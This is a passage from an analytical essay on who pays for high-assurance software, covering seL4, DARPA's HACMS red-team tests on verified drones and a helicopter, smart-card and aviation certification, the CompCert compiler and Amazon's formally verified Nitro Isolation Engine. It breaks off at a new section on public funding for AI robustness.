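Lack of expertise limits seL4's use more than price does, since the kernel and its proofs are free. Heiser says that most successful deployments have involved seL4's creators or companies that hired several UNSW graduates. His team is addressing this with LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 from small components, most of them under 500 lines. A second-year student wrote one of its network drivers in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux equivalent. DARPA supports the development of LionsOS, and the Cyberagentur is paying to verify it.

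## HACMS: verified vehicles attacked by experts

The seL4 proofs cover only a kernel, but an attacker usually wants to control the whole machine running on it. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA's HACMS programme put seL4 and other verified software into working vehicles and paid experts to break into them. The programme's managers report that the experts easily took over the original aircraft but could not disrupt the rebuilt ones. In their final report, the experts praise the work but list flaws that remained at the end. HACMS is the best evidence for the third premise of the precedent, that publicly funded systems held up against experts.

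### Why DARPA chose vehicles

Software helps control the brakes, throttle and steering of a modern car, and the computers that run it are networked with the stereo. In 2011 the researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage replaced all the software in a car without touching the car. One of their methods was a song that played normally on a PC but triggered a buffer overflow in the car's CD player. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes this attack and a later one on a Jeep, in which two hackers disabled the transmission while a journalist was driving on a highway. The Jeep attack revealed no fundamentally new weakness, but it led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

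These three writers all managed HACMS. DARPA presented the plan to potential contractors in February 2012 in a slide deck, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)*. It wanted tools that would generate code from a specification, along with a machine-checkable proof that the code was correct and secure. DARPA's programme summary, *HACMS*, says the main technical challenge was to make such proofs fit together, so that engineers could build a high-assurance vehicle from high-assurance parts.

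The agency had some reason to think this was now possible. Many questions about software can be answered by checking whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a very long logical formula, and the programs that do this had become much faster. On the same machine, the best one from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, and the best one from 2011 took 40 seconds. DARPA also had two substantial pieces of verified software to build on, seL4 and a French C compiler called CompCert. Fisher and her colleagues say these two were crucial to the decision to fund HACMS. Public research money had paid for much of the groundwork before the American military spent anything on the vehicles.

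HACMS received $8.25 million in fiscal 2012 and $16.1 million in 2013, according to the 2013 and 2014 editions of DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2015) lists $23.9 million for 2014, $24 million for 2015 and a request for $34.5 million for 2016. The first four years total about $72 million, roughly three times what LOCK cost up to 1992, without adjusting for inflation, but HACMS also paid for new tools, several vehicles and the red team.

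### The rules of the contest

HACMS worked with pairs of vehicles. In each pair, everyone on the programme could study and modify the open, experimental vehicle, but only people with ties to the manufacturer could work on the restricted one. For aircraft, the open vehicle was a hobbyist's quadcopter and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. University researchers could try a technique on the quadcopter and publish the code, and Boeing's engineers could then apply the technique to the helicopter without showing outsiders its design. DARPA's plans for 2016 also included an unmanned ground vehicle and an American-built car.

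Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company, led the red team. A security firm, Assured Information Security, carried out most of the attacks, and Oxford University contributed experts in formal methods. The threat model gave the attackers complete knowledge of each vehicle, including its source code, but no physical access, and it assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Fisher recalls in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the attackers even took part in design meetings. The managers concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once over a wide area, whereas sabotaging a thousand trucks by hand takes far more people.

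The red team first spent six weeks on the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves. Fisher and her colleagues suspect that the manufacturer had cared more about making sure someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out. The red team also quickly got into the computer system of Boeing's helicopter and from there reached the flight controls, according to DARPA's online case study *HACMS*. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

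The programme then ran for three 18-month phases. At the end of each phase, the builders had to hand over working vehicles, and the red team checked both how hard the vehicles were to attack and whether they still did their job. This prevented the builders from securing a quadcopter by removing the functions that made it useful.

### How the parts fitted together

The original quadcopter ran its software as a single block, so an attacker who got into any part could reach everything else. The builders gave it a more powerful processor and divided the software into tasks. They then replaced most of the code using several new tools and operating systems.

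| Part | Who built it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory | Galois, an American software company | A restricted programming language that produces C code without memory errors |
| Tower | Galois | Describes the tasks and the connections between them, then generates the code that links them and a model of the whole design |
| AGREE | Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota | Checks on the model whether the parts together have a required property |
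| Resolute | Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota | Organises the proofs into an argument that the whole system is secure |
| eChronos | NICTA | A small operating system for tasks with strict deadlines |
| seL4 | NICTA | Separates the partitions of one computer, from phase 2 onwards |

When the ground station orders the quadcopter to fly to a point, one task receives the radio message and checks who sent it, another plans the route, and a third controls the motors. If the first task is written in Ivory, an attacker cannot overwrite its memory with an overlong message, the way Kohno and Savage did with their song.

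However, that doesn't show that the three tasks work safely together. The engineers therefore give each one a contract, which says what the task assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. Write *A*₁ and *G*₁ for the assumption and guarantee of the radio task, and number the other two tasks in the same way. The engineers have to show that each task keeps its contract,

*A*₁ ⇒ *G*₁, *A*₂ ⇒ *G*₂ and *A*₃ ⇒ *G*₃,

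and that each guarantee is enough for the next task,

*G*₁ ⇒ *A*₂ and *G*₂ ⇒ *A*₃.

It follows that *A*₁ ⇒ *G*₃. If the radio task guarantees that it passes on only authenticated orders, and the planner guarantees that it plans routes only from those orders, the motors will follow only authenticated orders. If the engineers change the planner but not its contract, they need to check only that the new planner meets it.

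The argument fails if there is another way to reach the motors. For example, if the camera software can write directly into the motor task's memory, it can bypass the radio task's message checks. The model lists every permitted connection, and a build tool uses that list to generate the code that links the tasks. On a computer that runs seL4, the kernel stops software in one partition from reaching another by any other route. The builders still have to trust the build tool and the hardware.

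### Six weeks with the new quadcopter

After 16 months the builders delivered a quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, out of roughly 100,000 according to DARPA. It could hold its altitude and direction, and had about 80% of the original's ability to navigate between GPS points. The builders had proved three properties of the whole system:

1. Its software never reads or writes memory that it should not.
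2. It drops every message that is malformed or comes from an unauthenticated sender.
3. Every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets a response from the motor controller.

The third property covers only messages that arrive, because a proof about software cannot stop someone from jamming a radio. The red team spent another six weeks with the source code and found no way to disrupt the quadcopter wirelessly.

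"High-assurance" meant less in HACMS than it did for seL4. A program can be free of memory errors and still crash the vehicle. The seL4 team had needed 11 person-years to verify the full behavior of its much smaller kernel, so nobody could have done the same for 80,000 lines in 16 months. According to Fisher and colleagues, automatic methods can handle almost any amount of code but prove only simple properties, while the strongest methods need people with doctorates and reach their limit at around 100,000 lines. HACMS mostly used methods that took less work for the bulk of the code and kept the most laborious ones for a few critical parts.

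### An attacker who is already inside

Few manufacturers can replace all the software in a vehicle, so in phase 2 the builders added unverified software, a Linux system running a camera application. They also gave the quadcopter a second processor to make it more like the Little Bird helicopter. One processor flew the aircraft, and the other, the mission computer, ran seL4 with two partitions. The first partition contained the critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground, and the second contained Linux and the camera software. Boeing arranged the Little Bird's software similarly.

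The red team again failed to break in from outside. The managers then gave the attackers administrator rights on Linux, so they could run any code in that partition. In six weeks they could not break out of the partition or disturb the flight. They also attacked from the partition while the quadcopter was in the air and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft flew on normally.

DARPA later repeated the experiment on the Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots at the controls, and the attackers failed again. The agency says it was confident enough in the software to risk the pilots' lives, though the risk was presumably lower because the pilots could have taken over. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled, which is evidence that the new software was fast enough.

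The managers call this approach a "cyber-retrofit", by analogy with giving an old building new foundations to protect it from earthquakes. A vehicle's owner can keep old, unverified software as long as a verified kernel confines it and verified code does the critical work. The attack on the quadcopter also shows a drawback of this approach, because the separation did nothing to protect the camera, which is the reason for flying a surveillance drone.

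Phase 3 dealt with attackers who have inside help. The builders added a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software when the aircraft is about to leave a defined area, similar to the one Fisher had described to Muehlhauser. On the Little Bird, they proved that the geofence code was functionally correct, and seL4 protected it from tampering. In the final demonstration, a disloyal mechanic loaded hostile software, and a camera arrived with hostile software already installed. Neither attack could make the helicopter leave its zone.

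### What the red team still found

Publicity about HACMS often overstated the results. AFCEA, a military communications association, ran an article under the headline *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*, although Fisher claimed in it only that such systems were "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks". DARPA (2025) still claimed that the Little Bird system "has yet to be successfully hacked".

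The red team gave a more mixed account in Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017). The report credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says three kinds of vulnerability remained at the end of the programme.

Some of the specifications were wrong. An aircraft violated its geofence because the specification did not match what people wanted the fence to do. The testers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. The following numbers, which are invented, show how this can happen. A robot moving at 4 metres per second that can slow by 4 metres per second every second needs 2 metres to stop:

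4² ÷ (2 × 4) = 2.

A proof can show that a robot's software always starts braking at least 2.5 metres from an obstacle. If the real brakes are half as strong as assumed, the robot needs 4 metres to stop and can hit the obstacle, although the proof is still valid.

Communications were another weak point. The programme's managers had decided early on that many aspects of communications security were out of scope, and Draper was not surprised to find vulnerabilities there. The testers had also found a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The quadcopter's second property does not obviously rule this out, because a recorded order from the real operator is well formed and may still pass as authentic.

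Finally, people misused the tools. Non-experts could not always tell what each tool was designed to prove, so they could overestimate its guarantees.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Fisher's summary that the red team could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles in any later test. Part of the difference is probably that Fisher was writing about the quadcopter and the helicopter, so the crash of a ground vehicle doesn't contradict her. But the geofence failed on an aircraft, and Draper does not say which one or whether the failure required an attacker, leaving the details to separate assessment reports for the government. "Yet to be successfully hacked" may be true of the Little Bird if it means that nobody took over the flight controls under the programme's rules.

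### How much the tests prove

HACMS has an advantage over the NSA's attack on INTEGRITY because the red team also spent six weeks on the original vehicles. It found serious weaknesses in every one of them, so incompetence alone does not explain its failure to disrupt the rebuilt aircraft.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formal methods, though. The original quadcopter had no security, and the new one checked who was sending its orders. A competent team could have added that check without proofs, and its quadcopter might also have withstood six weeks of attack. To measure what the proofs contributed, DARPA would have had to pay a second team to secure the same quadcopter by conventional means. Fisher and colleagues report no such comparison.

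The phase 2 result is better evidence, since an attacker with administrator rights on Linux is already past the passwords and message checks. The only remaining barrier is the separation between partitions, which the seL4 team had proved. An unproved separation kernel such as INTEGRITY might also have lasted six weeks, but as long as the proof's assumptions hold, it applies to every program an attacker could run in the partition, including those the red team didn't have time to write.

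Six weeks is short compared with the years an intelligence service could spend studying a weapon, and Fisher and colleagues do not say how many people took part. DARPA later let anyone at the DEF CON hacking conference attack the quadcopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it was possible to break into the camera software but not to move from there to the flight controls, which agrees with the red team's results. However, a few days at a conference can't test the quadcopter as thoroughly as a long, well-funded attack, and visitors have little reason to reveal a method that a government would pay for.

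The vehicles were also fairly simple. A quadcopter accepts a small set of commands, and its designers can specify exactly which messages are valid. The managers excluded physical access and faulty hardware, both of which matter for a drone that the enemy shoots down and takes apart. The red team's results are strong evidence that a verified kernel can confine a hostile program on a small vehicle, but much weaker evidence that anyone can secure a whole military system.

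### What the managers learned

Fisher and her colleagues advise against verifying existing software. To prove something about old code, a specialist first has to study it to work out what it was supposed to do. Programmers who know they will have to supply a proof can write code that makes the proof easier. This is why the builders replaced most of the quadcopter's software instead of proving the old version correct.

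The managers also advise against verifying everything. The best candidates are parts that protect or support many other programs, such as kernels, compilers, sandboxes and encryption code. Engineers should test the code before attempting a proof, because a buggy program cannot be proved correct and a test may find the bug sooner and with less effort. Testing first also frees specialists to work on the unusual cases that testers tend to miss. The managers recommend restricted languages like Ivory and as much automation as possible, partly because a computer can rerun a proof after each change and show which steps no longer work.

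The economic problem remains. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Verification delays a product, and the verified version is often slower because each shortcut in the code needs its own proof. The managers expect full proofs always to be too expensive for some industries unless regulation, liability or insurers require them. That supports the first premise of the precedent, but the people who ran the best-known public programme also saw other ways to pay for assurance. They thought verification might become "a very good investment" if companies in certain industries had to pay for the damage their bugs cause.

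### Waiting for contracts that demand proofs

The managers hoped that HACMS would lead military agencies to require proofs of correctness when they bought new systems. Companies would learn the skills needed to win those contracts, then use them on civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. The Orange Book had relied on a similar idea, and it failed at the upper levels partly because agencies waived their own requirements. The plan's success therefore depends on agencies writing these requirements into contracts and enforcing them.

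Some people in the industry wanted strict requirements early on. In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) recommended that critical systems carry guarantees down to the machine code. They noted that nobody yet required this kind of formal proof, because until recently people had considered it infeasible, and they argued that cost was no longer a barrier. They all had a stake in seL4. Half worked for General Dynamics, which had bought Open Kernel Labs and planned to use seL4 in products, and the others worked on seL4 at NICTA.

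During phase 3, HACMS researchers worked with several military programmes to study where the new tools might help. They looked at small ground robots, kits that let military trucks drive themselves, control screens on ships, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some included a trial on part of the system. Daigle (2017), in *Rockwell Collins and HACMS team to secure DARPA platforms from cyberattacks*, reports that DARPA chose a team led by Rockwell Collins in April 2017 to protect further platforms. That contract ran through 2018 and covered land, sea and air, according to Microwaves & RF's *DARPA Seeks Protection from Cyber Attacks* (2017). DARPA says it has since applied the tools successfully to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. But in these projects a research agency was still paying to introduce the technology, which is different from an ordinary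 buyer requiring a proof before accepting a truck.

Section 1657(c)(3) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, which became law in 2018, directed the Defense Department to study formal programming languages and other methods developed under programmes such as HACMS. Fisher presents this clause as a result of the programme's success, though it only required a study and did not oblige any contractor to prove anything.

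DARPA's current programme, Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), aims to address the shortage of experts by giving ordinary defence and aerospace engineers proof tools that fit into the software they already use to build and update their products. This is a sensible response to Draper's finding that non-experts misjudged what the HACMS tools guaranteed, although engineers could still misunderstand what easier tools guarantee.

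One of its projects, INSPECTA, brings together several participants in HACMS. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads it, and the partners include Proofcraft and Heiser's group in Sydney. Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* describes a plan to use formal verification at each level to link the requirements, design, code and finished system on seL4. Heiser's group is contributing its operating system, LionsOS. The first phase, from March 2024, was for proving key properties of the critical components. In the second, the group was to help its partners use LionsOS and show that engineers could change a component and re-verify it with little effort. The goals of the last phase, which was due to start in September 2026 and run for a year, include making the system and its proofs easy to use for engineers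 with no background in formal methods.

DARPA has also begun jointly funding projects with each of the armed services, under its Resilient Software Systems Capstone programme. The projects last about 24 months and use equipment already in service. They measure how much resilience formal methods provide, and how much money, time and expertise the services would need to adopt them. Joint funding is a better sign of demand than a demonstration that DARPA pays for alone, because the services could have spent their share on something else.

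The same programme suggests that the hoped-for cycle has barely begun. In 2025 DARPA was still calling for "urgent, broader adoption" and gathering the cost figures that a procurement officer would need before demanding proofs. Military contracts are often secret, so some may already require proofs. But more than a decade after the red team first failed to break into the quadcopter, neither the 2018 clause nor PROVERS nor the Capstone projects require a supplier to deliver one.

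## Smart cards, aircraft and cloud services: when private buyers paid

Some private companies already pay for stronger evidence than most defence contracts require. Makers of bank cards hire laboratories to attack their chips with lasers, aircraft manufacturers pay for tests that makers of office software wouldn't run, and Amazon has proved the correctness of much of the code that isolates its cloud customers from one another. These cases count against the second premise of the argument from precedent, that states paid for most high-assurance software, but they don't refute it, because governments were customers, regulators or research sponsors in most of them.

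### Chips that a thief can take home

Smart cards, such as bank cards and SIM cards, contain a small computer on a single chip, as do modern passports. The chip stores a secret key that it uses to show the card is genuine, and a thief who extracts the key can make a working copy. The thief can take the card home, so the threat model has to include measuring the chip's power consumption for hints about the key and firing a laser at the chip to make it skip a check.

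Chips, smart cards and related devices made up 712 of the 1,786 products with a current certificate in July 2025, or 40%, according to Common Criteria. They make up 32.8% of all the certificates sec-certs has recorded. Part of the difference may be because their certificates last longer. The French passport-software certificates that sec-certs lists for mid-2026 last five years, while the American one for Juniper's switches lasts two.

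The official statistics don't show how many of the 712 chips and cards reach EAL5. The whole list had only 529 products at EAL5 or above, so at least 183 of the 712 were below that level.

The EAL is not the best measure of a chip's resistance to attack. Eurosmart, the industry's European association, wrote the standard protection profile for security chips, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified a new version this year (Eurosmart, 2026). The 2014 version required only EAL4, but it added the most demanding of the Common Criteria's five grades of vulnerability search. The assurance therefore comes mostly from experts attacking the chip, and only a little from proof. Formal methods are still feasible, because a card's operating system is small and seldom changes. *System Evaluation and Assurance* lists such systems among the few products simple enough for the highest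 evaluation levels.

### What banks want and what passport offices want

Banks usually lose money when criminals copy their cards, so they have a direct reason to pay for chips that are hard to copy. Mobile operators have a similar reason, because someone with a cloned SIM can run up charges that the real customer refuses to pay.

A laboratory examination can add very little to the cost of each card. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the examination costs $3 million and the manufacturer sells 100 million chips. The manufacturer has to recover 3 cents per chip. A bank that issues a million cards then pays $30,000 for the examination and breaks even if the better chip prevents 100 frauds of $300 each.

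The Common Criteria list probably understates this private demand, because industries also run their own evaluation schemes. The payment networks evaluate chips through EMVCo, a company they own jointly. TrustCB, which issues Common Criteria certificates, also advertises schemes for transit tickets, digital car keys and the mobile operators' association on its *EUCC Certificates* page.

But a bank may also want a certificate so that it can push fraud losses onto customers, as with the payment terminals. *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes the same motive among banks that buy smart cards. For such a bank, having the certificate matters more than having a secure product. The motive probably depends on the type of fraud, because a bank can hardly blame cardholders if criminals copy thousands of cards, but it can more easily blame one customer who disputes one withdrawal.

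Passport offices, by contrast, pay to protect the public from forged passports. Vendors compete for this business. Biometric Update's *MK Smart, Aventra gain high-assurance certifications for digital identity markets* reports that MK Smart, a Vietnamese company, obtained an EAL5+ certificate from Spain's National Cryptologic Centre for an operating system in a configuration common in electronic passports and national identity cards. MK Smart did not need a government research grant for this, but governments are the product's main customers.

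Government and private demand are hard to measure separately because a manufacturer can sell the same certified chip to a bank and a passport office. Certificates for the software that runs on the chip are more informative, and some French ones are for travel-document software. Counting certified card software by purpose would give a rough idea of the state's share, although the chips themselves still couldn't be assigned to either kind of buyer.

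Certified chips have also failed badly. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that chips from Infineon, some of them certified at EAL5+, had been generating weak encryption keys since at least 2012. A shortcut in Infineon's software gave the keys a recognisable structure, which let an attacker compute the secret half of a common 2,048-bit key from the public half alone. This took at most about 140 years of processor time, which could be divided among thousands of rented machines for $20,000 to $40,000. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on some 760,000 identity cards until their holders updated them. Licensed laboratories had attacked the chips for years and missed a mathematical flaw that academics found from outside, so private and state buyers both got less assurance than they thought they had paid for.

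### Aircraft: no approval, no sale

Regulators must approve each new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, so an airline can't save money by choosing a less thoroughly tested flight computer. For software, regulators accept evidence that follows DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA and its European counterpart published in 2011. Manufacturers may propose another method but normally use DO-178C.

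The manufacturer first works out the worst thing that could happen if a piece of software failed. That determines its level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on each decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | Every outcome of each decision |
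| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

For example, software might allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level A, testers need at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the lever pulled. These tests show that either condition can block the command. The levels also limit the expense, since the software that plays seat-back films doesn't need the same evidence as the flight controls.

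Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours. Safety engineers use a rule of thumb that showing a million hours between failures takes at least a million hours of testing. *System Evaluation and Assurance* gives a mathematical justification for this rule. By that rule, a single test aircraft would need to fly continuously for at least 114,000 years to show a billion hours between failures. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers therefore provide evidence of how they specified, wrote and checked the software, and a supplement allows them to replace some tests with proofs.

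Manufacturers pay for this work and recover the cost from aircraft they may sell for decades. They avoid changing approved software because each change means more checking. When software fails, passengers are harmed most, but the manufacturer can also lose a lot of money. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, and the crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

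The same case shows how the scheme can fail. A faulty sensor triggered a flight-control function that, as designed, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified unintended activation of this function as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The mistake lay in Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, so more testing against the specification would not have fixed it.

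DO-178C deals with accidents, while separate standards cover deliberate interference. Aviation is strong evidence that companies will fund expensive assurance if they can't sell without it. It is weaker evidence about security against skilled attackers, who, unlike accidental faults, can study the aircraft and try again.

### A compiler that started in a public laboratory

A compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions, and a compiler bug can introduce a fault into a correct program. At level A, manufacturers have to check any machine code that they cannot trace back to the programmers' code. Some have therefore switched off the compiler's optimisations, which rearrange code, and accepted slower software.

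An alternative was CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy's team began developing in 2005 at Inria, France's public research institute for computing. CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, and the team proved that each step preserves the program's meaning. As with seL4, the proofs combine to show that the final assembly code is what Fisher and colleagues call "provably equivalent" to the source. The guarantee applies only to programs whose behaviour the C language defines. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) gives the project's size as about 42,000 lines and three person-years.

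Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested the claim in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the output. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

They found a few bugs in CompCert, all outside the proof. Some were in the part that first reads the source code, which nobody had verified at the time. Others came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert sometimes exceeded the limit, and the next program in the chain rejected the result. After Leroy's team fixed the bugs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong translations. CompCert was the only compiler in the study with this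 result.

HACMS also tested its vehicles before and after the rebuild, but the original quadcopter had no security, so the results could not separate the effect of the proofs from that of basic precautions. The compiler study was a fairer test of what proof adds because it compared CompCert with established compilers. It used random programs rather than skilled attackers, but it is good evidence that the proof eliminated the kinds of errors that ordinary development had left in the other compilers.

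Airbus engineers worked with Leroy on a trial of CompCert for level A flight-control software, partly because the proof might let them turn optimisations back on. The trial shows that a major manufacturer took the compiler seriously, but it doesn't show how many aircraft fly with code compiled by CompCert. CompCert is free for research, and since 2015 the German company AbsInt has sold commercial licences and support. Customers now help pay for its upkeep, after public money paid for much of the difficult work.

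### Why Amazon took up formal methods

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and storage, and no regulator made it use formal methods. Its engineers started using them in 2011 because they kept finding bugs in systems that had passed every normal check. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) explain that people are bad at judging how often "extremely rare" events occur in a large service. Amazon's storage service S3 was handling 1.1 million requests a second at its busiest. At that rate, an event that occurs once in a billion requests happens about every 15 minutes.

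The engineers chose TLA+, a language for describing a design precisely. They used it with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a small version of the design allows. Rath applied both to DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. He had already tested it extensively and written informal proofs. He learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker then found a bug that could lose data if particular failures and recovery steps occurred in the wrong order. It found three bugs in DynamoDB in total, one of which appeared only after 35 steps.

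By 2015, Amazon's engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems. The specifications in the published examples ran from 102 to 939 lines, and new users needed two or three weeks to get useful results. Using TLA+ takes much less work than proving code correct, but it checks only the design, usually modeled with a few machines instead of thousands. It also can't predict some large failures, such as those in which a brief slowdown makes customers' computers repeat their requests and the extra load keeps the service slow.

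Leslie Lamport developed TLA+ in computer companies' research laboratories, so the public contribution was smaller than for CompCert. The returns were also mostly private. Losing customers' data would damage Amazon directly, and its engineers could use the specifications to check whether a faster design was still correct. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* reports that such checks let engineers cut a step in a database from two network round trips to one and a half. In another case, engineers made a common encryption routine up to 94% faster on Amazon's own processors and proved the new version correct. Encryption uses a lot of the cloud's computing time, so the savings from a faster routine can help cover the cost of the proof.

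Amazon uses proof mainly for a few security boundaries, such as the code that decides who may do what. Brooker and Desai say proof can be worth "the significant investment" there. For its permissions language, Cedar, the company proved security properties of one version and tested whether the faster version that customers use gave the same answers. Amazon published both versions, so outsiders can check the work.

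### A proved wall between cloud customers

AWS often runs several customers' virtual machines on one physical computer, and a hypervisor (also called a virtual machine monitor) keeps them apart. Amazon's hypervisor also schedules work and manages devices, which made it too complicated to prove correct. The company therefore moved the isolation code into a small separate component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the rest of the hypervisor no longer has direct access to customers' data. It must send the engine a request to do anything that affects a virtual machine, and the engine checks each request.

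The specification covers even pointless requests. For example, a virtual processor that tries to switch itself on must already be on, so the engine has to return a particular error and leave everything else unchanged. For confidentiality, the mathematicians proved a form of noninterference, as LOCK's team had done. If two machines differ only in their secrets and look identical to an observer, they must still look identical after any step, except where the design allows some information out.

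Engineers wrote the Nitro Isolation Engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust and checked its proofs with Isabelle, the software also used for seL4's proofs. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025, and the total had reached 330,000 by the launch in June 2026. Amazon calls this comparable in scale to seL4. That is fair for seL4's early proofs, but they have since grown to well over a million lines.

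Amazon claims more in its publicity than it has proved. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, lists "no unauthorized information flow between VMs" among the proved claims, without qualification. But Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that the proofs cover the main operations for managing virtual machines and only some of the engine's error handling. They don't yet cover the management of attached devices or the full handling of interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond. Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs also assume the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. Users of seL4 need to trust its compiler less on processors for which a tool has checked the machine code.

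Saidi says Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the wider Nitro system in 2023, three years before the engine launched. Until outsiders examine or attack the engine itself, customers have to rely largely on what Amazon says about it.

Legal liability does not obviously explain why Amazon spends this money. Under the AWS customer agreement (2026), Amazon provides the services "as is" and does not guarantee that customers' content will be secure. The agreement generally limits damages to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and the value of the content. A company that paid $20,000 in that period and lost $5 million could recover at most $20,000, unless the law overrides the agreement.

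Amazon faces a commercial risk. A flaw that let one customer read another's data could affect every computer with the same hypervisor, and it would undermine the main promise of a shared cloud. Amazon also depends on the system for its own business. Graviton, its own line of processors, supplied more than 40% of the AWS computing power that its shop used during a recent Prime Day sale (InfoQ, 2026). Graviton also accounts for over half of the processor capacity AWS is adding, so Amazon can spread the cost of the proof over a huge number of machines.

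It's unclear whether customers would have paid for the proof separately, because Amazon includes it with every computer that uses the new Graviton5 chip. InfoQ's report on the June launch (2026) describes early customers praising the chip's speed, including a 36% gain for the database company ClickHouse. Amazon may have judged that it needed the assurance more than any one customer did.

Amazon paid to put a proved hypervisor component into production, but universities had already developed the field. Mulligan names seL4 and two university projects, CertiKOS and SeKVM, as inspirations. Columbia Engineering presented SeKVM in 2021 as the first system to guarantee the security of virtual machines in the cloud through a mathematical proof. Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created Isabelle, is one of Chong's co-authors.

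### When private money is enough

A company's decision depends on how much of the loss it bears and how long the evidence remains useful. Write *D* for the yearly loss that better assurance would prevent, *s* for the share of that loss that falls on the company, including lost sales, and *T* for the number of years the checked component stays in use. Write *F* for the initial cost of the assurance and *m* for the yearly cost of keeping it up to date. The company gains by paying when

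*s* × *D* × *T* > *F* + *m* × *T*.

In the following invented cases, better assurance prevents $20 million of losses a year and costs $2 million a year to maintain.

| Company's share of the loss | Years in use | Initial cost | Company's benefit | Total cost | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | $40 million | $200 million | $60 million | Yes |
| A quarter | 10 | $40 million | $50 million | $60 million | No |
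| All | 2 | $40 million | $40 million | $44 million | No |
| A quarter | 10 | $10 million | $50 million | $30 million | Yes |

Amazon is closest to the first case, because it can lose a lot of business and keeps the component small so that its proofs are easier to maintain. A bank also resembles the first case when it bears the losses from copied cards itself. An aircraft manufacturer might be in the second case if it could sell unapproved aircraft, because passengers would bear much of the loss. The regulator changes the manufacturer's decision by making all of the manufacturer's revenue depend on the evidence. Software that changes completely every two years resembles the third case, unless it sells so many copies that the losses prevented are far larger.

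The last row shows how public research can help private buyers. CompCert's users did not have to finance the first proof of a practical C compiler, and Amazon started with proof software that academics had developed over decades. The second premise is therefore too broad. States paid for many of the methods, but companies paid to apply them when they had enough to lose or a regulator required it.

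The company also needs to know whether the evidence is sound. Amazon can ask its own mathematicians. Insurers run their own laboratories to test burglar alarms. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, such a laboratory might spend two weeks of one person's time, or $15,000, looking for flaws in a device. An insurer that approves a bad alarm has to pay for the burglary, so it has more reason to test carefully than a laboratory hired by the seller.

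Private funding can fall short even when all the experts agree on what to build. If the company in the second row spends $60 million, society avoids $200 million in losses over ten years, but only $50 million of those losses would have fallen on the company. AI companies face the same gap when the victims of misuse are not their customers.

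## Public programmes that already pay for AI robustness

Governments already fund work to make AI systems harder to attack. DARPA has run two programmes for this purpose. Britain has a testing institute, research grants and ARIA's Safeguarded AI, and the United States also has a small testing centre. Most of this work looks for weaknesses, and very little of it goes toward protecting commercial AI systems with safeguards that skilled attackers cannot get past, which is the approach the argument from high-assurance software supports.

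### GARD and the search for general defences

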